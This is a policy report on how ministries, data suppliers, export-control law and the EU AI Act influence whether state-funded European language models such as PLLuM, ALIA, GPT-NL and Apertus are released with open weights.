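The Polish ministry may have had the most influence over PLLuM when the first grant ended. Research in Poland reports that the consortium's work was due to finish in December 2024, and that the ministry provided 19 million złoty for a successor, HIVE AI, in 2025. The download page dates the new contract 25 March 2025. The contract's number and its description as a "targeted subsidy" are also public.

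With the renewal, NASK, which the digital minister supervises, took over as leader from Wrocław University of Science and Technology. The AGH University in Kraków, which supplies computing power, and the Central IT Centre, a government technology body, joined the consortium. Standerski told parliament that the old consortium had been "transformed" into the new one, while Radio Kielce reports him as saying that the ministry set up the new consortium.

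The leadership changed for ordinary reasons. HIVE AI is meant to put the models into government offices and mObywatel, the state's mobile app, and a state institute is a natural choice to lead that work. Nothing suggests that the ministry was punishing Wrocław for a decision about weights. Still, other institutions will have noticed that a university can lose the leadership a year after building a national model. Researchers who depend on one-year grants have good reason to find out what the ministry wants before they publish.

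Spain's sums are larger. In December 2024 SEDIA approved a further €40.4 million for BSC, almost five times the August grant for ALIA, to fund supercomputing, language technology and support for companies, according to BOE's *Resolución de 18 de mayo de 2026* (2026). BSC's core funding comes from elsewhere, and the science ministry, the Catalan government and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia agreed an addendum on it, published in BOE's *Adenda al Convenio entre la Administración General del Estado* (2025). Ara's *The Government allocates 57 million euros to finance the Barcelona Supercomputing Center* (2025) puts the funding approved that November at €57.2 million.

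BSC is funded from several sources, so it depends less on any one ministry than PLLuM's builders do. The digital ministry can't cut BSC's core budget alone. But a sensible director wouldn't risk €40 million of supercomputing and industry work over the licence for a Galician speech model, and the ministry wouldn't have to threaten that money explicitly.

### Appointments

Governments can also choose the people who decide whether to withhold weights. BSC's governing council renewed the appointment of its director, Mateo Valero, in February 2025. The state belongs to the consortium alongside Catalonia and the university, so its representatives have a say in who runs the centre, regardless of the terms of the ALIA contract.

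After an audit of BSC, a parliamentary committee passed a resolution, printed in BOE (2025), asking why Valero had stayed on as director since the consortium's creation. The committee also urged the governing council to seek changes to the founding agreement so that BSC's official purposes match what it does. The request about Valero's tenure had nothing to do with releasing models, but a director whose position has become a public issue may be less inclined to defy a minister.

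Appointing a new director is a slow way to influence a particular release, because replacing a director takes months and a model can be uploaded in an afternoon. Appointments matter more for a series of models like ALIA or PLLuM, where a sympathetic director can decide whether to release each model before anyone outside hears of it.

### Public embarrassment

When the French chatbot Lucie closed in January 2025, Linagora, the software company in the consortium behind it, publicly answered for the launch. This suggests that the consortium decided to close it, but doesn't rule out a phone call from a government official, since such calls seldom leave a written record.

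Ridicule was enough to make Linagora close the chatbot because Linagora could switch it off and had an obvious reason to do so. The weights stayed on Hugging Face and were much less embarrassing, because researchers expect a raw model to make mistakes, while the public expects sensible answers from a state-backed chatbot.

The same fear can influence a ministry before release. Officials who remember Lucie may ask for more testing, or for the weights to be released without a public chatbot. A weak model easily attracts this pressure because everyone can see its mistakes, but a capable model that gives detailed help with a cyberattack might cause no embarrassment until someone carried one out.

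The risk of embarrassment can also discourage a ministry from restricting a model. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced the ALIA project himself, and BSC advertised it as public, open and entirely publicly funded. SEDIA has the contractual right to choose a restrictive licence for the models that followed, but a minister who used that right would have to explain why a project the government had promoted as open no longer was.

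## How data suppliers gain a say over release

Newspapers, libraries and other data suppliers can influence a model's release by setting conditions before they supply their text, even though they rarely own any part of the model. Such conditions are a large part of why the Dutch model GPT-NL, which its makers announced as an open model in 2023, is now available only under a controlled licence.

### From open model to controlled licence

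The research organisation TNO leads GPT-NL. Its partners are the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023) announced the project and its €13.5 million in funding from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy.

Describing the project as "open" may not have meant that its weights would be released. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, explained at the launch that everyone would be able to see how the software worked and how it reached its conclusions, which is possible without downloadable weights. Van der Weide and colleagues, who also work at TNO, noted in 2026 that "open" has no single meaning and that providers can often choose how to label their own models.

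UKB (2025), the consortium of Dutch university libraries, instead describes the task as having to offer the model commercially to companies and for free to researchers and other non-commercial users. If the grant decision contains that task, the plan already included paying customers, and the current licence does not depart from it.

A search found neither the grant decision nor the licence text, so the account below relies mostly on the project's own statements and on second-hand descriptions of its published supplier terms.

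On the project's web page, *GPT-NL*, TNO promises open source code and detailed information about the training data, but it puts the weights under the controlled licence. In a February progress report, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), TNO said the team also planned to publish the public part of the training data on Hugging Face, along with descriptions of the copyrighted part. Outsiders can check much of the material used to build GPT-NL, but they can't test the finished model.

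### Whether the stated reasons hold up

TNO's project page gives two reasons for controlling the weights. The project team wants to know who uses the model and to be able to tell those users about changes, for example after a supplier has withdrawn its data. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) gives a third reason, recovering costs.

The first reason is sound but limited. If people have to request the weights, TNO knows who received them from it, but not who received a copy from a customer. The licence determines whether customers may pass copies on. TNO's page also doesn't list criteria for refusing applicants, whereas the Polish project PLLuM publishes them for its restricted models.

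The second reason fits what TNO has told its suppliers. The team first planned to let suppliers join and leave whenever they liked. It then concluded that it couldn't retrain the model for every request, partly because of the computing power needed and partly because every customer would have to switch to the latest version.

TNO now offers two options when a supplier leaves. The project can take measures to keep the supplier's content out of the model's answers, or the supplier can continue to be paid until a new version comes out. These options are meant to avoid a situation in which suppliers can never leave, which the report compares to the song "Hotel California". The report doesn't specify who chooses between the options.

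TNO can respond to a supplier's departure more easily if it has a list of customers. Many customers will run GPT-NL on their own servers, where a filter on the model's answers works only if they install it. TNO can send the filter to the customers it knows, whereas after an open release it would have no way to reach most users. But a message to customers doesn't remove anything from the weights they already have. Unless the licence obliges customers to delete old versions, weights trained on a departing supplier's articles could stay in use for years.

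Cost recovery is the hardest reason to check. Computer Weekly reports that the subsidy conditions require the project to recover its continuing operating costs, but it doesn't quote the conditions. TNO's progress report calls the scheme Faciliteiten Toegepast Onderzoek (facilities for applied research), which suggests that the state funded GPT-NL as a research facility. EU state aid law has an exemption for research infrastructure that requires operators to charge users a market price. The cost-recovery condition may come from that exemption, but this is a guess based on the scheme's name.

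Even a strict duty to recover costs wouldn't clearly rule out an open release. The project could publish the weights and charge for hosting, support or adapting the model to a customer's documents, though this would be riskier because other companies could sell the same services without having paid for the training. The cost-recovery condition is a reason to charge for something, but TNO chose to charge for the model itself.

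### Half of the licence revenue

The project owes its data suppliers a share of what it earns from licences. This is probably the strongest reason, though TNO does not list it.

Marketing OGZ's *GPT-NL-bouwen aan een soeverein en eerlijk taalmodel voor Nederland* (2025), a set of project slides, explains why the project offered data suppliers a share of its revenue. The project could not afford to buy data licences in advance, which would have cost millions of euros. It instead promised to pay suppliers 50% of the revenue from commercial licences and to spend the rest only on continuing GPT-NL. Suppliers can take their share in money or use it towards access to the model.

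The published terms are a little less generous than the slides. According to *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), Paul Keller's analysis for the European think tank Open Future, suppliers collectively get half of the *net* licence revenue. They receive nothing in advance, and a usage-based formula sets each supplier's share.

The word "net" could make a large difference to how much the suppliers receive. Suppose 50 organisations each pay €20,000 a year, for a total of €1 million. If the project may first deduct €400,000 in costs, the suppliers' half is €300,000. Without any deduction, it would be €500,000.

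An open release under a permissive licence would remove most of this income, because a bank that could download GPT-NL for free would have little reason to pay for a licence. The suppliers would have permanently given up their archives and would receive only half of the little income that remained.

As an intermediate option, TNO could publish the weights under a non-commercial licence and still charge companies, but it would then have to find and pursue those that used the model without paying. It could also release each version openly once its successor was on sale, when the old one earned little. A supplier might accept delayed release for a fee, but money alone wouldn't settle the publishers' second concern.

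### What the news publishers asked for

In July 2025 TNO announced its largest data deal, with NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of Dutch commercial news publishers. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) reports that NDP's members supplied articles from more than 30 national and regional titles, and that the project expected the articles to double its high-quality Dutch data. The national news agency ANP also joined.

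The publishers had a strong bargaining position. Slides in TNO's *GPT-NL* (2026) show training running from 16 June to 15 December, so the model was already in training when TNO announced the deal. Saskia Lensink, the product manager, says in the progress report that this was when she thought the data collection would succeed.

Lensink recalls that the publishers worried mainly about what happens to their articles once they are in a model. TNO accepted "strict agreements" and extra technical measures to stop anyone extracting the articles. An open release would weaken some measures more than others. Anyone who has the weights can leave out a filter that blocks certain answers, but if the team trained the model in a way that makes it less likely to memorise text, that protection stays in the weights.

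Customers under the controlled licence also have the weights, so they could in principle try to extract articles. The licence reduces the number of people who can try and gives TNO known customers to pursue if an archive leaks. This protection is modest, but a publisher would reasonably prefer it to anonymous downloads.

A 2025 Munich court judgment against OpenAI, cited in UKB's advice, adds to the legal risk. The court held that memorising song lyrics in the model itself infringed copyright, separately from repeating them in answers. The judgment was not yet final when UKB wrote its advice. If other courts follow it, publishing the weights of a model that has memorised newspaper articles could amount to distributing copies of them.

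The deal gives more influence to organisations than to writers. Keller cites the Auteursbond, the Dutch authors' union, which found it unclear whether and how journalists would share in the payments.

### What the Content Board can do

Suppliers can also gain influence through the project's Content Board. According to Computable, a supplier first settles the licence terms, which can state that it keeps ownership of its data. It then signs a "content contributor agreement" and delivers the data. Once the developers have removed personal information, the supplier can join the board.

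Joining the board is voluntary. TNO calls it a kind of consortium with a shared goal, and says it chose this form so that suppliers would be more than one-time sellers. TNO's *GPT-NL*, a page on its site for new ventures, describes the board's purpose as protecting copyright holders' interests and giving them a voice in the model's future.

KB, the national library, is a confirmed member and has been on the board since 2024. It supplied only public-domain texts, so members don't need to own copyright in what they supply. In return, the library "has a say in the development and future of the model". No full list of members turned up, and it is unclear whether NDP has a seat.

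None of these descriptions mentions a vote or a veto. "A voice" and "a say" could mean anything from an annual meeting to a right of approval, but they fit an advisory body best. An organisation that could block a release would probably say so when explaining to its own public what it got in return for its data. The progress report refers to work on the board's governance, so internal rules presumably exist and might specify the board's powers.

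If the board only advises, TNO could release version 2 openly even if the board objected. TNO would still need the publishers' permission to use their archives in the new version, and they could refuse to license them for an open model. TNO plans to resume collecting data for version 2, so the publishers will soon be able to set conditions again. These contracts are their main source of power, which they would have even without a board seat.

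For version 1, the suppliers' say over release depends on the contracts they have signed. If a contract permits training only for a model under controlled access, the supplier would in effect have a veto over open release. A promised share of revenue would give suppliers less power, since TNO could argue that it was keeping its promise even if open release left no revenue to share. The suppliers would reply that TNO had deliberately eliminated that revenue. TNO says that the same public rules apply to every supplier's licence, so no single publisher should have a secret veto.

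### Rights-holders who never signed

People who didn't agree to supply data can also affect a release. SURF asked the Dutch universities for texts from their online repositories, and the university libraries had their copyright working group examine the request.

The group concluded that the universities couldn't give permission because they don't own the copyright in most of the texts. Students own it in their theses, doctoral candidates or their publishers own it in dissertations, and publishers own it in many journal articles. GPT-NL's rule is to use data only if the supplier has the right to license it, so a university's "no objection" would not be enough.

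After discussing the working group's advice of May 2025, the library directors agreed that they did not object to the use of articles under two Creative Commons licences, CC0 and CC BY. CC0 waives the author's rights, while CC BY requires users to credit the author and indicate any changes. In December the working group urged the directors to withdraw their statement on CC BY, because language models usually don't credit authors or indicate changes.

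UKB's working group also said that rights-holders whose work was used for training without permission could claim damages from the universities and ask a court to order the model off the market. Such an order would be much more effective under a controlled licence, because TNO could pass it on to every customer, which it couldn't do after an open release. TNO's wish to know its users therefore seems more sensible than its short explanation suggests.

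The plan to sell licences increased the number of people who could object. EU copyright law lets research organisations with lawful access to texts analyse them for scientific research even if the rights-holder objects. For other purposes, including commercial ones, rights-holders can opt out. The working group places GPT-NL under the opt-out rule because TNO will also offer it to companies. The project therefore needed permission partly because it wanted to sell the model, and it committed itself to selling when it promised suppliers a share in return for that permission.

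For GPT-NL, TNO chose to use only material that it had been given permission to use, although the law didn't require this. Keller points out that the second rule allows a developer to use anything whose owner has not opted out, which would have included much of the open web. GPT-NL's suppliers therefore have more influence over the model than copyright law alone would give them.

### Why Wikipedia is missing

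GPT-NL also left out Wikipedia. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text, but there was concern that its licence might force the project to publish the weights.

Wikipedia's licence has a "share-alike" condition, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted article to use the same licence. A translation, for example, must be as free to reuse as the original. According to Keller, the GPT-NL team assumed that the condition might also cover a model trained on the articles, and so require them to release it openly. An open release would have been incompatible with a controlled licence and a promise to the publishers.

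Keller considers this reading "almost certainly not true" and cites a 2024 legal analysis by Martin Senftleben and Kacper Szkalej, which found that share-alike doesn't apply to model weights. The condition covers adaptations of a text, and it is hard to call a file of numbers an adaptation when it contains no recognisable article. According to UKB's advice, the licence conditions also don't apply where the law itself permits the use of a text, because the user then doesn't need the Creative Commons licence.

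The Munich judgment gives the cautious side some support. If memorised lyrics count as a copy inside a model, then memorised Wikipedia articles might too, and whoever distributed the model would be distributing those articles. But this is far from establishing a duty to license the entire model openly. A court could just as well order the developer to stop distributing the model or pay damages.

I think Keller has the stronger legal argument, but TNO had more to lose than an ordinary developer. If it used Wikipedia and the unlikely reading proved correct, it would owe Wikipedia's authors an open model while also owing the newspapers control over it. Avoiding that risk meant giving up Dutch Wikipedia, one of the best freely available sources of factual Dutch text.

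### Whether the wider roll-out took place

TNO planned the wider roll-out for the second half of 2026. It would let companies and public bodies buy a professional licence and give researchers access. There is no public sign that it had begun by early December.

A test version of GPT-NL went to a first group of organisations in February. TNO described five "launching customers" and wanted ten. The five were actually projects from three organisations. The Ministry of the Interior financed three, and TNO and the NFI, two of the model's developers, ran the others. In one project, GPT-NL answers questions for Gem, a chatbot that almost 30 municipalities use. Another tests whether the model can help civil servants write clearer letters. According to Computer Weekly, each customer pays for staff time and a licence during a test of three to six months.

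In June, KB began its own study of using GPT-NL to search old newspapers, books and magazines. It listed only three other launching partners and expected the public version at the end of the year. In September, Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), a Dutch privacy group's interview with the team, discussed further cooperation with companies and governments but did not mention a launch. In late November, TNO's project page advertised a newsroom test with the publisher DPG Media, but no general release.

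### The dispute over quality and secrecy

Few outsiders can judge whether the model is worth waiting for. Keller wrote in June 2026 that nobody with access had described its performance on the record, and that this secrecy had made the model easy for critics to dismiss.

The best-known criticism comes from Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the NFI's work on GPT-NL until September 2025. In a blog post that Keller summarises, he analysed test results that TNO had quietly published in a technical document in late 2025. The tests, all in Dutch, covered factual knowledge, reading comprehension, grammar and summarising. He compared GPT-NL with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2, a more recent European model. GPT-NL did barely better than guessing on factual knowledge, and at least two of the three other models beat it on every test, although none of them was built specifically for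 Dutch.

Keller then asked how much of this was due to the strict data policy. He added the smaller version of the Swiss model Apertus to the comparison. It was trained on the open web, excluding websites that had opted out. Apertus has 8 billion parameters and GPT-NL has 26 billion, yet Apertus did better on all four tests. It scored 41.46 on factual knowledge, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is a perfect score. GPT-NL scored about 61 in summarising, roughly what even a model that can't summarise Dutch well scores on that test.

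These figures have limits, most of which Keller acknowledges. The two models differ in more than their data policy, and Apertus was trained on a larger and more varied collection of text. The GPT-NL scores also date from before the team trained the model to follow instructions. Such training can raise scores somewhat, though Rijgersberg doubts it would change them dramatically.

The amount of Dutch text may explain part of the gap. Rijgersberg puts it at under 55 billion tokens, about a tenth of GPT-NL's training data. A single EU-funded collection of web pages has more than 150 billion. TNO's slides give a total of about 540 billion tokens, which the model went through three times. Descriptions of GPT-NL that give 1.8 or "nearly two" trillion tokens seem to count that repetition, so they overstate the amount of distinct text.

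The GPT-NL team describes the results more favourably. In its progress report, it says GPT-NL summarises better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", and in the March slides it claims that GPT-NL beats OLMo2, an American open model, at tasks such as summarising. Neither document includes scores. These claims are hard to reconcile with the published test, unless later training helped a lot or the team used a different measure.

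The GPT-NL team does not appear to have replied directly to Rijgersberg. Its closest response is that critics are judging GPT-NL by the wrong standard. IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026) reports on an April talk in which Lensink presented "good enough" as a deliberate choice for a project with €13.5 million. She said that the model works well when given the relevant documents along with the question, but acknowledged that it struggles without clear input and needs work on simplifying texts. In September the team told Privacy First that GPT-NL was not meant to compete with the largest models, and defended its record on transparency by pointing out that it had published a full assessment of the privacy risks.

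That is a fair answer to people who expected a Dutch ChatGPT, because a model that summarises a document it is given doesn't need to know many facts. But it addresses the complaint about secrecy poorly, because a municipality can't learn from a privacy assessment how well the model summarises. TNO could let independent researchers test the weights and publish their findings without giving up its licence fees.

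The model's quality also matters to the suppliers, who receive half of the revenue. Keller argues that if GPT-NL can't compete, their share will be "50% of next to nothing". In that case, the public would have lost an open model to a controlled licence that protects little income for journalism. The publishers would still have kept their articles out of a freely downloadable model, which may matter more to some of them than the money.

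### Norway's experiment with copyrighted text

The Norwegian project Mímir, which the National Library led at the request of the culture ministry, tested more directly what publishers' texts add to a model. De la Rosa and colleagues trained 17 models of their own and varied the data, whereas Keller had to compare two models that differ in many ways.

Researchers built a basic text collection and an extended one that added copyrighted books and newspapers. On each, they trained one model from scratch and another that started from an existing model by the French company Mistral. They then trained further models on different kinds of text, such as newspapers, non-fiction, fiction or translated books, to see which kinds helped.

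Adding books and newspapers together tended to improve the models' performance on Norwegian tasks, while adding only fiction seemed to worsen it. The result supports news publishers' case for payment more than novelists', although a test of other skills, such as writing stories, might have favoured the novelists.

The Mímir project measured the effect of adding licensed text to a broad collection that already included web pages. GPT-NL has licensed newspapers but leaves out most of the web, so Mímir's results don't settle the Dutch dispute. The Norwegian finding that newspapers are valuable is compatible with Keller's view that they are no substitute for everything else.

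Mímir promised to withhold weights only for the 13 models trained on the restricted texts, not for the four trained without them. GPT-NL trained a single model on all its data, so the conditions on the newspapers affect the whole model. TNO could have trained a second version without the newspapers and released it openly, but that would have taken more computing time and probably produced a weaker model.

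It is less clear who made the Norwegian decision. The rights-holders had consented to the use of their works in a study, so the restriction was probably a condition of their consent. The library also had its own reasons to keep the publishers' trust. Nothing suggests that the ministry had to order the library to withhold the weights.

Norwegian rights-holders later reached an agreement on the use of their works in language models. The text of the agreement was not found for this report, so it is unclear whether the library may publish weights trained on those works or only train on them. A rights-holder can permit training but refuse publication of the resulting weights.

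## Export control and the EU AI Act as grounds for stopping a release

An authority that has no contract with a project can still stop a release if a statute gives it the power. Export control law, the EU's AI Act and data protection law all give such powers to some extent. An export authority or a privacy regulator can act before the weights are uploaded, but the European Commission's power under the AI Act mostly begins once a model is public, when an order achieves much less.

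### What EU export law covers

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Annex I lists the items that need authorisation, and the EU amends the list periodically to follow international agreements, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The list includes nuclear materials, advanced chips and software for breaking into computers.

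Under Article 2, making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU counts as an export, and uploading a file to Hugging Face does this. The exporter is whoever decides to make the file available. Recital 13, in the text on Lexaris, lists researchers among the people who may be involved in exports and acknowledges that universities find the rules hard to reconcile with the free exchange of ideas.

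Annex I of the EU Dual-Use Regulation still had no entry for the weights of general-purpose language models after its update in autumn 2025, so a European team normally needs no export licence to publish them.

An authority could argue that a model's weights contain listed "technology", meaning specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. This argument might work for a model trained on confidential manuals for uranium centrifuges. It would be weak against a model trained on public web pages, particularly one like Apertus, whose testers got only fragmentary answers when they asked about weapons.

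### Whether a first upload can be exempt

If weights did fall under a listed entry, the team would check whether an exemption applied. Notes in Annex I exempt software and technology "in the public domain", and technology that amounts to basic scientific research. "In the public domain" here means "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", even if someone still holds the copyright, so a model under Apache 2.0 would qualify once it was online.

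Weights that have not yet been made available do not qualify for the public-domain exemption from export control. Uploading them puts them in the public domain, but the upload is also the export. Read literally, the exemption therefore never covers the first release of a listed item, even if the team firmly intends to publish it.

A Dutch court took a similar view of a scientific paper in 2013. The virologist Ron Fouchier and his group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence before sending the manuscript to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received one, and his employer challenged the requirement in court. The district court sided with the government. It held that the paper contained new findings, even though its methods were already public,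 and that the work had too practical an aim to count as basic research. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving the question open.

The best objection to the literal reading is that it would require a licence for every first publication about listed technology, and few researchers ever apply for one. The literal reading also fits badly with academic freedom. But the purpose of the controls supports it, because an exemption for anything a person plans to publish would let an exporter avoid the rules by publishing the item.

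The research exemption would rarely apply to a national language model. It covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim, and most of these projects are meant to produce a tool for ministries and companies. Norway's Mímir experiment comes closer to qualifying, although it was also meant to inform a compensation scheme.

Under these definitions, weights that applicants may not pass on are never in the public domain, so GPT-NL and the restricted PLLuM models could not use the public-domain exemption even years after their release. This has little effect while Annex I doesn't list such weights, but that would change immediately if the EU added them.

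### The catch-all clauses

Several articles let authorities control unlisted items. Under Article 4, a national authority can inform an exporter that such an item is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that carry them. It can do the same for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The exporter then needs a licence, which the authority can refuse.

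An open release reaches every country, including those under embargo, so an authority that had seen alarming test results could try to use Article 4 against it. The word "intended" makes this difficult. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent is not necessarily intended for that, and the authority would have no particular buyer or shipment to point to. The broader phrase "may be intended" helps the authority somewhat. A court might accept that some downloaders would surely have such plans, or it might require evidence about an actual recipient.

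It is also unclear whether the public-domain exemption, which appears in the notes to Annex I, applies to Article 4, since that article covers items not listed in that annex. This would hardly matter for a first release, because the weights would not yet be public.

An exporter that is aware that an item is intended for one of these uses must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. A research team that discovers a dangerous capability probably has no such duty, because it has not learned that anyone plans to use the model that way. The team can still ask the authority.

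Article 5 covers unlisted tools for covert surveillance that may serve repression, a category that would seldom include a language model. Article 9 is broader and lets a member state require a licence for unlisted items, or prohibit their export, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 for certain chip-making machines. A government could in principle use it to control the export of weights for models above a chosen size. It would have to adopt and publish a national measure, though, so Article 9 suits a lasting policy better than a dispute over a single imminent release.

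### Which national authority decides

National authorities issue these licences, not the Commission. The exporter applies to the authority of the member state where it is established, such as the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) in Germany or the Inspectorate of Strategic Products in Sweden. A Commission recommendation for research organisations, published on EUR-Lex, also treats export authorisations as the responsibility of national authorities.

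In a consortium, it could matter which partner uploads the model. If Charles University decided to publish an OpenEuroLLM model, the Czech export control authority would be responsible. A German order under Article 4 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation would bind a German partner that wanted to publish the same file, but most dual-use items can move freely within the EU, so the Czech university might already have a copy. To stop the university from publishing it, the German authority would need to persuade its Czech counterpart to issue a similar order.

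Apertus comes under Swiss law. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) decides on dual-use exports, using a list that closely follows the EU's. SECO is the authority behind the export-control step in ETH Zurich's software checklist.

### How US law treats published weights

American law gives more protection to a team that has not yet published. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, don't apply to published software or technology. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it, as long as people are allowed to pass it on.

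A separate provision exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, a condition the European definition does not include. To qualify, the research must also be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish, and the researchers lose the exemption if they accept restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A project such as OMAI, which exists to produce open models, could therefore argue that its weights are outside the regulations from the start, unless one of its contracts restricts publication.

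Since 2020, these exemptions have excluded computer files for printing certain gun parts, so the regulations cover those files even when someone posts them online. BIS could try to write a similar exception for dangerous weights, though it would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Weights would be harder to defend as speech than source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read.

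### The rise and end of the 2025 rule on weights

The United States briefly had an export rule for model weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule also covered some models trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

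The rule exempted open-weight models of any size, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A developer could exempt its model by publishing the weights, so the rule was never a strong basis for stopping an open release.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but the rule remained in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters at the time that the original rule was still legally in effect.

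That uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and introduces new controls on chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the classification for model weights is gone, which leaves American export law with no entry specifically for them.

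### Blocking one model by letter

Commerce can still act against an individual developer, as it did on 12 June 2026 when it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, an order similar to those under Article 4 of the European regulation. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making the Mythos and Fable models available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to access to them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

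The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The letter had kept the models from general use for 18 days without a new law or a public hearing.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had the power to send it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad types a prompt and gets an answer. That question doesn't arise for a weights file, since sending the file abroad transfers the model itself.

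Commerce would have to send a letter against an open release before the upload, because such letters can cover only items subject to the export regulations, and published weights are not. It would also have to show that the model was not fundamental research intended for publication. A company with a commercial model would find this hard to dispute, but a university that had promised from the start to publish its weights would have a much better defence. Even so, the university's managers might rather wait 18 days than test that defence in court.

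The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that ten days before the letter, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for companies to share their most advanced models for review before release. It criticises the government for then suspending the models under criteria the public had never seen, and calls for legislation.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

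Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026, but members had proposed several. A House bill in July would have authorised the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

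*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals under consideration in December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | How it would control a release |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models would need approval before releasing them |
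| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would test models inside companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations would verify models, with no binding federal safety standards, and the government could block dangerous ones |

The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

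All three are aimed at the most advanced models, so a publicly funded model of 8 or 70 billion parameters would probably fall outside them. Their effect on OMAI would depend on which models the final law covered, and industry is already lobbying on that point. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2 December 2026) reports an appeal by the Business Software Alliance, which argues that open weights lower costs for companies across many industries.

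### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, already includes a power to restrict models. It sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

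Under Article 53, a provider has to do four things:

- keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

These duties began on 2 August 2025. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, providers must publish the training summary at once for models first released after that date, but have until 2 August 2027 for older models. The later deadline applies to Lucie, which was released before the duties began, but not to Apertus, which was released in September 2025.

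Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence has to let people use, modify and distribute the model freely. GPT-NL's controlled licence and the research-only licence of some PLLuM models would not meet that test. The Act gives projects a small incentive to publish openly, since a team that restricts access out of caution has to produce more paperwork.

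The EU AI Act does not apply to a model made solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. A free download can count as putting a model on the market, but only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A university could argue that giving away a research model isn't commercial. That argument would be more convincing for a single experimental model than for Apertus, which its makers update regularly and invite companies to build on.

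### The compute threshold and Apertus

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must evaluate the models, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The open-source exemption doesn't cover these models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

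A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. The Apertus technical report gives 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for the larger model:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

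That is 63% of the threshold. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, and adding 30% would still give only 8.2 × 10²⁴. The same formula puts other state-funded models much further below the threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens in training | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
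| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% |
| GPT-NL | 26 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.5% |
| Lucie | 7 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.3% |
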